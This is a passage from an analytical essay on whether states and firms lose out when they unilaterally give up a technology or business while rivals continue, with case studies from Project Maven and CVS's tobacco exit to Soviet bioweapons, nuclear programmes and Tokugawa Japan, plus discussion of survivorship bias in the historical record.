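Critics have long suspected that such promises are mainly for show. The headline of Kelleher (2018), *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, sums up an early complaint about Google's principles, which allowed a great deal of military work. The Intercept (2019) later obtained an email in which Google executive Kent Walker said that the company taking over Maven would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google could therefore still supply computing power for the project after it stopped supplying custom AI. The landmine pledges and IBM's exit raise similar doubts, because the landmine companies gave up work that contributed little to their income and IBM's promise left room for later contracts.

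But the landmine case also suggests that a promise can have drawbacks for a firm even when it has no sales to lose. AAI, a defence contractor, told Human Rights Watch that it did not make mines and did not intend to. When the organisation proposed to list it among the companies that had renounced them, AAI asked to be left off. Only 17 of the 47 companies made such a pledge, and more would probably have done so if it brought good publicity without any drawbacks. Some may have wanted to keep the option of future mine work, or to avoid annoying the Pentagon.

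Google's withdrawal from Maven was a real sacrifice, even if it acted mainly to protect its reputation, because it expected the contract to become worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its promise on weapons also lasted for years after the protests died down. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence of commitment, because the company kept its two limits after the government penalized it and competitors accepted the work. It may still have had a commercial motive, since a reputation for keeping such limits may attract employees and customers who dislike its rivals' contracts.

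## What rivals did when one side stopped

After Google left Project Maven, Palantir and other companies took over the work, as one would expect in a race between rivals. But other rivals have matched the restraint, as the Soviet Union did when Bush withdrew tactical nuclear weapons in 1991. Still others continued in secret, or continued openly and gained little.

A rival can fill the gap quickly if it has spare capacity or can easily copy what the other side gave up. It has a reason to continue in secret if continuing openly would hurt it politically and outsiders cannot check whether it has stopped. It gains only if the expected advantage was real, and it may take decades for either side to find out.

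### DuPont's production of PFOA

3M's exit in 2000 covered both PFOS and PFOA. Buyers of PFOS-based stain repellents could switch to other products, but DuPont, a large PFOA customer, needed it as a processing aid to make fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes Teflon. DuPont says there was no replacement at the time, so in 2002 it began making PFOA itself to keep supplying customers with critical applications.

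DuPont started producing PFOA that autumn at the Fayetteville Works in North Carolina. It took blood samples from the first workers beforehand so that it could measure any later rise in their PFOA levels. Within three months of the start, tests indicated PFOA in groundwater under the plant, according to the PFAS Project's *Fayetteville, North Carolina*. DuPont told state officials, but the public did not find out until May 2005. The company then denied responsibility.

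The new production may not have caused that contamination. DuPont's *Biennial Report for the Manufacture of APFO* (APFO is the form of PFOA it made) covers tests of four wells in early 2003. Three of them, two new and one older, had no measurable PFOA. The fourth did, but it was near a sump in another part of the site, so the PFOA could have come from earlier work there. DuPont also found no measurable PFOA in the water it discharged to the Cape Fear River in 2003 and 2004.

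3M's exit moved some PFOA production to DuPont for more than a decade, though the share is unclear because DuPont made the chemical only for its own use. DuPont promised in the mid-2000s to phase out PFOA and finished in 2015. It switched to a related chemical called GenX, which it made at the same plant and which scientists later found in the Cape Fear River.

When DuPont took over the production, it also took on the risks that 3M had left behind. In 2005 the EPA fined DuPont for concealing what it knew about PFOA, and this was still the agency's largest fine ten years later, according to EWG's *Poisoned Legacy* (2015). The same year, DuPont agreed to a settlement worth more than $300 million with people living near its plant in Parkersburg, West Virginia. The fine and the settlement both concerned conduct that began long before 3M's exit, but they made PFOA a much less attractive business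 to have taken over.

### CVS and the measurement of leakage

In February 2014 CVS, the second-largest American drugstore chain, announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. It expected to lose about $2 billion in annual revenue, which Chain Store Age breaks down into $1.5 billion of tobacco and $500 million of other goods that tobacco customers bought. Profit was expected to fall by about 17 cents a share in a full year. Lincoln Daily News' *CVS to become first major U.S. drugstore to drop cigarettes* (2014) reports that analysts expected CVS to earn $4.47 a share in 2014, so the loss came to roughly 4% of profits.

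CVS had a commercial reason to accept this loss, because it wanted more business from doctors, hospitals and health plans. Its chief medical officer, Troyen Brennan, thought dropping tobacco would give the company a competitive advantage in making deals with physicians, PBS reported. CVS's larger competitor, Walgreens, was still selling tobacco (Felberbaum 2014, *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales*). Smokers also had many other places to buy cigarettes, since pharmacies accounted for less than 5% of American cigarette sales in 2009, according to KFF Health News' *CVS To Stop Selling Cigarettes By Fall*.

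To estimate leakage, one compares what a firm gave up with how much the total activity fell. If a firm gives up an amount A and the total falls by D because of this, then:

**λ = 1 − D/A**

If CVS gave up 100 packs in sales and smokers bought 10 fewer packs overall as a result, rivals sold the other 90, so leakage was 90%. The drop caused by CVS's decision is hard to measure because cigarette sales were already falling and some smokers quit every year.

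Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) ran two analyses in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*. For the first, they followed 8,952 households in a national panel whose members scanned everything they bought. All had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling them in September 2014. The researchers counted a household as having stopped buying cigarettes if it bought none for six months. After adjustment for income, earlier purchases and other differences, households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop than those that had never bought them there, with a plausible range of 6% to 81%.

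Such households had bought an average of 13 packs in three months, compared with 30 for households that shopped elsewhere, and light smokers may find it easier to stop. Polinski and colleagues also compared the six months after the exit with the same months a year earlier, to allow for seasonal changes in smoking.

| Households that stopped buying cigarettes | A year earlier | After CVS's exit |
|---|---|---|
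| Bought only at CVS | 17% (20 of 121) | 27% (25 of 94) |
| Bought elsewhere or at both | 12% (578 of 4,914) | 12% (589 of 4,884) |

These figures allow a rough estimate of leakage. Going by the previous year, about 83% of the CVS-only households would have kept buying cigarettes if CVS had gone on selling them, and 73% did so after it stopped. About 88% of the households that would have continued (73 divided by 83) therefore bought them elsewhere.

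But CVS-only households bought only about a quarter of the cigarettes CVS sold to the panel. The rest went to households that also bought cigarettes elsewhere, and these households were no more likely to stop than those that had never bought at CVS. If none of the households that also bought elsewhere cut down, leakage measured in packs was about 97%.

The second method gives a very different answer. Polinski and colleagues compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with three states where it had no stores. They estimated that CVS's exit reduced cigarette purchases in the 13 states by 95 million packs, or 1%, over the following eight months. At about $6 a pack, roughly the average price at the time, CVS's entire national tobacco revenue was equivalent to some 167 million packs over eight months. If the exit did remove 95 million, leakage was less than 43%, because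 some of those 167 million packs would have been sold outside the 13 states.

The two estimates could differ partly because CVS ran a large advertising campaign against smoking, which may have reached people who never bought cigarettes there. People who kept smoking may also have bought less. The state figure still looks too large. Losing a convenient shop should have had much of its effect at once, but sales did not drop measurably when CVS stopped selling cigarettes, and the gap between the two groups of states then widened month by month. With only three states for comparison, some other difference between the groups could have produced that trend. The household estimate is more believable, although it is based on fewer than 100 CVS-only households after the exit.

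Both methods measure purchases, so neither shows how many people quit smoking. A smoker could get cigarettes from a friend, and two smokers could share a household. CVS paid for the study and took part in its design, analysis and approval, and all six authors, including Brennan, worked for the company at the time.

*Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020) used a telephone survey to study the effect of CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes. Over two years, attempts to quit rose by 2.21% among smokers in counties with many CVS stores, compared with those in counties that had none. The study found no effect in rural areas and no change in the balance between daily and occasional smoking. CVS's decision probably prompted some people to try to quit, but competitors almost certainly took over most of its cigarette sales.

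### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, using microbes found in nature. According to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), it decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. A secret order in 1971 created Biopreparat, whose civilian research served as a cover for weapons work. The Soviet Union nevertheless signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in April 1972.

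Biopreparat became part of the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, put its staff at more than 30,000. Its scientists worked on weapons against people, livestock and crops, and tried to create strains better suited to war than natural ones. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow ordered it.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. A military biological facility stood just upwind, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had lobbied Kissinger in 1969, led a team there in 1992. It found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on the same day.

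Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates the defection to late October, though Zilinskas gives March. Documents that Hoffman obtained show that the Soviet Foreign Ministry reacted in January 1990 by proposing to tell the West that an investigation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under way. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange of information would contradict earlier Soviet claims, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

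That May the British and American ambassadors formally protested. In August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, met the American secretary of state with prepared notes that read, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts who visited the facilities in January 1991 came away more suspicious. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the programme had violated the convention and ordered it to stop. Alibek moved to the United States later that year and described the programme in detail. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again claimed that it had been purely defensive.

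### Why the Soviet programme grew

The people who argued for the new Soviet programme claimed that the United States was still working on the weapons. Security officers told Biopreparat scientists the same in briefings, according to interviews by Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg. When a Soviet delegation toured the former American laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The timing suggests that Nixon's renunciation might have encouraged the Soviet Union by giving it a chance to get ahead in a field its rival had left, but the programme's advocates did not present it that way.

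The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the American programme had ended, and some leaders may have seen an opportunity, but there is little direct evidence of this. Zilinskas also describes a group in the Soviet Defence Ministry that considered biological weapons ineffective and unnecessary alongside nuclear ones. The American decision may have strengthened this group's case and so worked against the expansion.

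American deception is a more plausible contributor. In their history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas report that American intelligence spread false stories that the United States was secretly making biological weapons after 1969. They contend that Soviet officials increased anthrax production at least partly because they believed these stories, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Garthoff had already asked in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether the deception had been too clever. If Leitenberg and Zilinskas are right, the United States undermined its own restraint by persuading Soviet officials that it had not given up the weapons.

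Even without American agents to mislead them, Soviet officials received false information, because Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win money for weapons. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain populations. Soviet readers probably assumed the article reflected official policy, as a similar article in their own country would have.

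The best-supported explanation is that the programme would have grown anyway. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, supported him. The Soviet Union also faced a hostile China, which it had fought on their border in 1969.

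None of these motives depended on the American renunciation. If the United States had continued its programme, Ovchinnikov could have made his case more easily by pointing to a real threat. The false stories may therefore have had more effect on how much anthrax the Soviet Union prepared than on whether it built Biopreparat. These judgements are provisional because the key Soviet documents remain secret and most witnesses were scientists without access to high-level decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's admission that they could not settle some of the most important questions, including why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

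### Whether the United States was harmed

Ed Regis considered Nixon's decision naive and called it "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", as quoted by Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology. The United States did face a greater danger than it knew, because for most of two decades a hostile state was developing diseases against which Americans might have had no vaccine or effective drug.

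But an American arsenal would not have removed that danger. Anthrax bombs do not protect anyone from an enemy's anthrax, and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent and its defensive research. An American programme would have helped only if it had made the Soviet Union build less or hesitate more. Judging by the arguments Soviet officials used, it would probably have made them build more.

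The Soviet Union gained little visible advantage from its biological weapons. It could not use them to threaten anyone while it denied having them. Zilinskas observes that the words "biology" and "biological" never appear in two volumes of interviews with senior Soviet planners about their strategy. He attributes this to extreme secrecy, which would also have made the weapons hard to include in ordinary war plans. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet Union never completed a system for delivering the agents by its SS-18 long-range missile.

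The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens. It harmed the United States mainly later, when Washington paid to dismantle the Stepnogorsk plant and worried that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills. Zilinskas warns that parts of the programme survive in closed Russian military institutes and could support a new one. It was also partly luck that the Soviet Union never attacked with these weapons. If it had, nobody would describe the outcome as harmless, even though an American stockpile might not have prevented the attack.

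### The American supersonic airliner

A rival can also continue openly and find that there was little to gain. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The following year President Kennedy launched a program to build a larger, faster American competitor, with the government paying most of the development costs. Boeing won the contract, and airlines reserved more than 100 delivery slots.

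By 1971 the US government had spent roughly $1 billion on a supersonic airliner without finishing a prototype. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and the sonic booms, and some scientists feared damage to the ozone layer. Supporters argued that if the United States stopped, airlines would buy foreign aircraft and American jobs would go abroad. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. Some members doubted that the aircraft would make money, so the vote was only partly an act of restraint. But the Nixon administration, Boeing and many airlines believed that the country was giving up a valuable market to an active rival.

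Concorde then had no competitor in the Western market. Airlines had taken options on more than 70, but in January 1973 Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs, and most others followed. Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned a lot of fuel, which became much more expensive later that year. Only the British and French national airlines flew it, with 14 aircraft in total. Development had cost more than £1 billion, several times the original estimate, and the two governments never recovered the money. British Airways eventually ran its Concordes at an operating profit, but only because taxpayers had already paid for most of the aircraft. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers for just seven months.

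The United States was one of the most important markets for supersonic airliners. In 1973 it banned civil supersonic flights over land, so Concorde could not fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles. The ban applied to American aircraft too, but it shows that a country can stop producing something and still affect what its rivals earn from it.

Concorde's defenders argue that it taught British and French engineers to work together and helped prepare the European industry for Airbus, which later became Boeing's main competitor. Any such gain is hard to separate from the effect of the governments' heavy support for Airbus itself. Airbus succeeded with ordinary subsonic aircraft, a market the United States had never given up.

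### Plutonium reprocessing

Reprocessing plants dissolve used nuclear fuel in acid to separate the plutonium and uranium, which reactors can use again. Plutonium can also fuel a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. President Gerald Ford responded in October 1976 by announcing that the United States would defer commercial reprocessing until the world could control the risks. In April 1977 his successor, Jimmy Carter, deferred it indefinitely. A large, nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened.

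Both presidents hoped that other countries would reconsider. Britain, France and Japan carried on because they expected uranium to become scarce. They planned to use the plutonium in breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. If uranium had become scarce, an American nuclear industry without such reactors might have fallen far behind.

Uranium became cheap, and utilities ordered far fewer reactors than governments had forecast. Breeder reactors proved expensive and unreliable. France closed its largest, Superphénix, in the late 1990s after years of interruptions, and Japan's Monju ran for only a few months in total after a coolant leak in 1995.

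Britain opened a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in 1994, partly to serve foreign customers. A serious internal leak came to light in 2005, the plant ran out of orders, and it closed in 2018. Japan began building its own plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. The operator has postponed completion more than two dozen times, most recently in 2024, when it set a target of early 2027. France has done best. It gets roughly a tenth of its nuclear electricity from fuel containing recycled plutonium, though it too has found this fuel more expensive to make than ordinary uranium fuel.

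Events in the United States are better evidence that there was little to gain from reprocessing. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company started reprocessing again. Companies may have feared that a later president would reinstate the ban, but with uranium so cheap, they also had little reason to take the risk.

The United States lost little commercially when its rivals kept reprocessing, but their plutonium made the American halt much less effective against the danger that had prompted it. The world still ended up with much of the plutonium that Ford and Carter had wanted to avoid. Britain alone accumulated about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, some of it belonging to foreign customers. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the stock could in principle supply material for about 17,500. In 2025 the British government decided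 to turn its plutonium into a stable solid and bury it.

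## Survivorship bias in the historical record

Survivorship bias can make unilateral restraint look safer than it was. It is the error of judging from the cases that left a record when the missing cases differ from them. The United States lost little by giving up its supersonic airliner, and DuPont, 3M and CVS all survived their exits, but these cases don't show that stopping alone is usually safe, because some outcomes are more likely to be remembered than others. Gaps in the record also make restraint look rarer, because a state or firm that never takes up a technology may leave no record of that restraint.

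### How a case becomes known

A case becomes known only if someone turns down an opportunity, leaves evidence of the decision and attracts a historian, journalist or campaigner who recognises it as restraint, and cases drop out at each step.

Some of the gaps in the record make restraint look better than it was. A small firm that refuses its main customer and then closes will probably leave no archive, and no business school will write a case study about it. A gesture that no rival answered and that changed nothing is also easy to forget. The surviving evidence comes disproportionately from open governments and lawsuits. Historians can follow the argument among Nixon's advisers because the United States declassified the minutes, while many of the Soviet papers remain secret.

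Other gaps in the record hide cases of restraint. A technology that nobody started to develop leaves no cancelled contract or empty factory. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas observes that people readily remember new weapons and failures of arms control, while proposals that nobody built tend to end up as footnotes. He therefore thinks known cases may understate how often restraint occurs. South Africa could easily have been missing from the record. It built and dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret, and the world learned of both only because President F. W. de Klerk announced them in 1993.

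Some bad outcomes stay in the historical record. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory in 1991 and pledged in 1994 to give the weapons up to Russia, which later invaded it more than once. *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (2025), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, notes that Ukraine never had operational control of the weapons, though it could have used them to develop its own programme. Ukraine also gave them up under an agreement, so this was not unilateral restraint. But it is probably the best-known example of a state that disarmed and suffered for it, which suggests that countries' failures are harder to forget than firms' failures.

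### A worked example

Suppose 100 parties stopped while their rivals continued, and 30 fared well and 70 fared badly. If 80% of those that fared well and 20% of those that fared badly left a record, historians would find 24 successes and 14 failures. They would conclude that 24 of 38 parties, or 63%, had fared well, when the true share was 30%.

The error depends only on the ratio between the two recording rates. If a is the share of successes that leave a record and b is the share of failures that do, then:

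**recorded odds of success = true odds × a/b**

The true odds here are 30 to 70, and a/b is 4, so the recorded odds are 120 to 70. Historians can't reverse the calculation because nobody knows the real ratio, but they can use the formula to work out how large the bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. With 24 successes and 14 failures on record, stopping would have failed more often than it succeeded if successes were more than 1.7 times as likely as failures to be recorded. If failures were more memorable, the bias would run the other way. Swapping the two recording rates would leave 6 successes and 56 failures on record, a success rate of 10%.

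Abstentions that left no record complicate the count. Suppose another 100 parties turned down the same kind of opportunity before starting, 80 of them fared well, and only 5 of the 100 left any record. Suppose also that 400 parties went ahead and 90% of them are known.

| | Actual number | Fared well | Number on record | Fared well, on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after starting | 100 | 30 | 38 | 24 |
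| Never started | 100 | 80 | 5 | 4 |
| All that held back | 200 | 110 | 43 | 28 |
| Went on | 400 | – | 360 | – |

In this example, a third of the 600 parties held back, but only 11% of those on record did (43 of 403). Of all the parties that held back, 55% fared well, compared with 65% of the 43 on record. Restraint therefore looks much rarer in the record than it was, and somewhat safer.

The quiet abstentions raised the true success rate from 30% to 55% only because most of them were assumed to have gone well. If the quiet abstainers had fared no better than the parties that stopped later, the true rate would have stayed at 30%. Finding more cases of restraint shows that restraint is more common than people think, but not that it is safer.

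### Hindsight about value and motive

Even a recorded case can mislead if later writers misjudge what the party gave up. An abandoned technology often looks worthless afterwards, as biological weapons did to many people after 1969. Sometimes this judgement is correct, but a technology can also look worse than it would have become if work on it had continued.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how this happened with nuclear power. Early reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so companies were slower to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. Nuclear power is now expensive partly because countries rejected it, but someone who sees only the current cost might conclude that they lost little by doing so.

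The opposite error is to credit conscience for a decision that had more to do with cost. Companies have a reason to make this error because it flatters them. DuPont's executives said that science alone had settled the question of CFCs, even though the company had substitutes to sell. Researchers looking for restraint can make the same mistake without any such interest. Maas writes that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring.

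One reader objected that batteries were a much more likely cause, since electric cars could not compete with petrol ones until recent advances in lithium-ion technology, and pointed to a chart in which average battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that the two explanations were hard to separate, because electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank, and more demand might have brought more investment in batteries. Under either explanation, buyers were choosing the car they preferred rather than giving something up to avoid a danger, so this is a poor example of restraint.

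### Two collections of restraint

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that somebody delayed, declined or abandoned. He says that many need much more investigation and that his ratings of the strength of the restraint are subjective. People who cite the number of cases as evidence are going further than he does.

The candidate cases differ greatly. Maas's essay includes the flying shuttle, a weaving device that appeared in 1733, some five thousand years after people began weaving. Nobody had thought of it earlier, so the delay was not a case of restraint. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest among the country's elite. These cases show that useful technologies can arrive late or not at all, but they provide little evidence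 about whether a party can safely stop while a rival continues.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if states and firms simply followed their interests. A list of cases of restraint can show that it sometimes happens, but not how often, because the list leaves out the cases in which a state or firm faced a similar temptation and went ahead.

AI Impacts is stricter about motive, but it also starts from cases that look like restraint. Its researchers brainstorm, ask other people for suggestions and choose promising examples to study. By October 2023 they had investigated three, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists with rough estimates of the value given up.

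| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards were cautious |

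Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Few scientists studied it until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, after which the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but the first one for COVID-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts suggests that regulators and ethics boards are cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

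The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts itself acknowledges, is that it is unclear who could have captured the enormous benefits to society. The temptation for any one party may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Pfizer, for example, might have gained little by finishing its vaccine two months earlier, because demand would not have disappeared in that time.

The cases are also weak tests of the idea that those who hold back lose to their rivals. A country that cooled the planet would have cooled it for everyone, so others lost nothing by letting it go first. Vaccine makers worked under similar ethical rules, and no competitor gained by ignoring them. Nuclear power comes closest to a real test, because Italy banned it while neighbouring France kept building reactors. But Italy did not lose a contest with France, and the main harm it suffered was higher costs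 at home.

AI Impacts also names plausible cases that it has not investigated, including CFCs. The CFC case needs investigation because DuPont expected to profit from a substitute, so it did not clearly resist a temptation.

### Counting abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Cases of restraint are easier to count among nuclear weapons programmes. A serious programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, employs many people and draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, so it tends to leave evidence whether or not the state finishes a bomb. Researchers can therefore list the states that stopped as well as those that continued.

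In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 more countries might get the bomb within a decade. Levite found that many states had reversed course, held back, or hedged by keeping the means to build a weapon later. He gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that discouraged them from seeking weapons, and warned that some could resume their efforts.

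Later counts are more precise. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) identifies 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The number that launched a programme is less settled, since one announcement of the paper gives 16 and another gives 17.

The share of states that stopped short of a bomb depends heavily on which states are counted. Of the 31 that explored the idea, 21 (68%) never acquired a weapon. Of the 17 that launched programmes, seven (41%) never did, and the share is 38% if only 16 programmes are counted. *Deproliferation Dynamics*, a doctoral dissertation, reports that nearly three times as many states have stopped their nuclear weapons activity as have kept their programmes, which implies a share of almost 75%. The higher figures include states that did little more than consider a bomb and had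 less to give up.

Some states credited with nuclear restraint may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that alarmist intelligence estimates attributed weapons ambitions to states whose nuclear work had other purposes, and that scholars then built their datasets on those estimates. If so, some "reversals" were recorded because an outside analyst corrected a mistake, although the state changed nothing. This bias makes restraint look more common than it was, whereas secrecy hides it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

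Some states that stopped their weapons programmes were forced to. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

Mattiacci and Jones describe the earlier evidence on reversal as largely piecemeal. They use a multistate model, which estimates the chance that a state will move from one condition to another, whether by starting to pursue a weapon, acquiring one or reversing course. The model also includes the years in which a state did not change. This removes much of the bias that comes from studying only dramatic reversals. It does not show whether the states that stopped were better or worse off, which would require following their security for years afterwards.

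### Sweden and South Africa

Even with a complete list of states, a researcher would still have to decide which ones unilaterally stopped pursuing nuclear weapons while facing a rival. Sweden began research relevant to a nuclear weapon in 1945 and debated building one in the 1950s. It had dropped the idea by the time it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The treaty let the Soviet Union, Sweden's most likely enemy, keep its arsenal, so Sweden gave up an option its rival retained.

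Sweden was officially neutral during the Cold War, but a Swedish commission reported in 1994 that the country had secretly prepared to receive Western military help. Sweden's leaders may have felt able to do without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to deter a Soviet attack.

Researchers need a rule for such cases. One rule in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) treats a superpower as a state's ally in an international crisis if the two had a formal defensive alliance and the superpower had no such alliance with the state's opponents. A dataset that applied only this test would record Sweden as unprotected, while one that also counted informal expectations might record it as protected.

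South Africa developed a small nuclear arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes. It had no ally to protect it. The Soviet Union had supported its enemies in Angola and still had thousands of nuclear weapons, but Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement signed in 1988, and the Cold War was ending. None of South Africa's neighbours had nuclear weapons. The white minority government was also negotiating the end of its rule, and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs.

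Whether each country counts as an example of stopping alone therefore depends on two definitions.

| | Only a formal alliance counts as protection | Expected help also counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Any nuclear-armed adversary counts as a rival** | Sweden and South Africa | South Africa only |
| **Only an adversary that poses a serious threat at the time counts** | Sweden only | Neither |

All four combinations are defensible, and each gives a different answer. The strictest is probably the most useful for assessing race logic, because falling behind is less dangerous for a state that has an informal protector or faces a fading threat. A researcher who used the loosest would count two cases as successes for stopping alone, though they may owe more to American power and the end of the Cold War.

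### Japan and the gun

Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms is one of the most striking examples of restraint, and Maas includes the Tokugawa shoguns' restrictions among his cases. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, did much to popularize the story with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), which argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637 and became almost entirely free of them.

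Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings for English-speaking readers. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order villagers to surrender their weapons, including guns. In practice, officials mainly cared about who could carry swords in public, because swords distinguished warriors from everyone else. They let villagers keep guns for hunting and for protecting crops from animals.

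The surviving counts are hard to reconcile with a country that had given up the gun:

- Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641.
- In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000, while its warriors had only 200.
- On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836.

After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels. His successor gave them back in 1639.

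The Japanese did show restraint in how they used guns. According to Enomoto, historians have found signs of an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not fire on each other. Villagers took guns to protests to use as signals, and in the mid-eighteenth century the central government generally forbade lords to shoot at protesters unless the protesters used guns first. Both sides kept their weapons and could retaliate, so this looks more like reciprocation with a hedge than renunciation. It also depended on a central government that could punish anyone who broke the peace, and rival states have no such authority above them.

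The myth spread because it was useful to people who disagreed with each other. Supporters of gun control cited Japan as proof that disarmament could work. David Kopel, an American advocate of gun rights, accepted the same history but argued that disarmament had required a dictatorship. Some Japanese scholars of international relations repeated the story because they relied on English-language books rather than Japanese historians.

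*Differential Technology Development* calls two other well-known examples, China's historical bans on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, "highly debatable". China's bans targeted pirates and rebels, and their purpose and severity changed over the centuries. There is little evidence of a comprehensive Ottoman ban, which may be largely a story that Europeans told to explain what they saw as the empire's backwardness.

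### What a fair sample would require

A fair sample would include every state or firm that faced the same kind of temptation, selected before anyone knew which had stopped or how they had fared. Human Rights Watch came close to this in its landmine survey, which selected companies for their past work on mines and counted those that refused to stop as well as those that promised to. It did not follow all of them long enough to compare their later profits, so the survey shows how common restraint was but not how it affected the companies financially.

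Including failures also lets researchers look for causes. Sandberg compares successful bans with unsuccessful ones, such as those on recreational drugs and file sharing. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. He could not have learned this from the successes alone, because these conditions might have been just as common among the failures. But he chose memorable cases, so his comparison may still have survivorship bias.

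Researchers would need to use documents written before the decision to judge the value of what a party gave up, and to define in advance what counts as a rival, a guarantee and a good outcome. It would help if the people classifying the cases did not know how they ended. Reasonable definitions can give different answers, as they do for Sweden and South Africa, so researchers should report the results under several of them. They should also follow every party for the same length of time, including those that later resumed what they had given up, went bankrupt or merged.

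Some cases would still be missing, but researchers can estimate how many. Suppose two teams search separately for cases of restraint. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 cases, or 30%. If it found the same share of all cases, its 30 cases are about 30% of the total, so the total is about 100. Between them the teams found 58, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

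This method assumes that the teams work independently and that every case is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would probably find Nixon's renunciation and miss the small firm that closed, so the estimate would be too low. No search can find a decision that left no evidence. For such decisions, a researcher can only calculate how many there would have to be, and how different their outcomes would have to be, to change the conclusion.

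## AI developers that held back while rivals went on

AI companies have held back models since 2019, often while competitors were free to release their own. The halts of 2026 are too recent for anyone to have chosen among them with hindsight, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies themselves.

### Language models held back before ChatGPT

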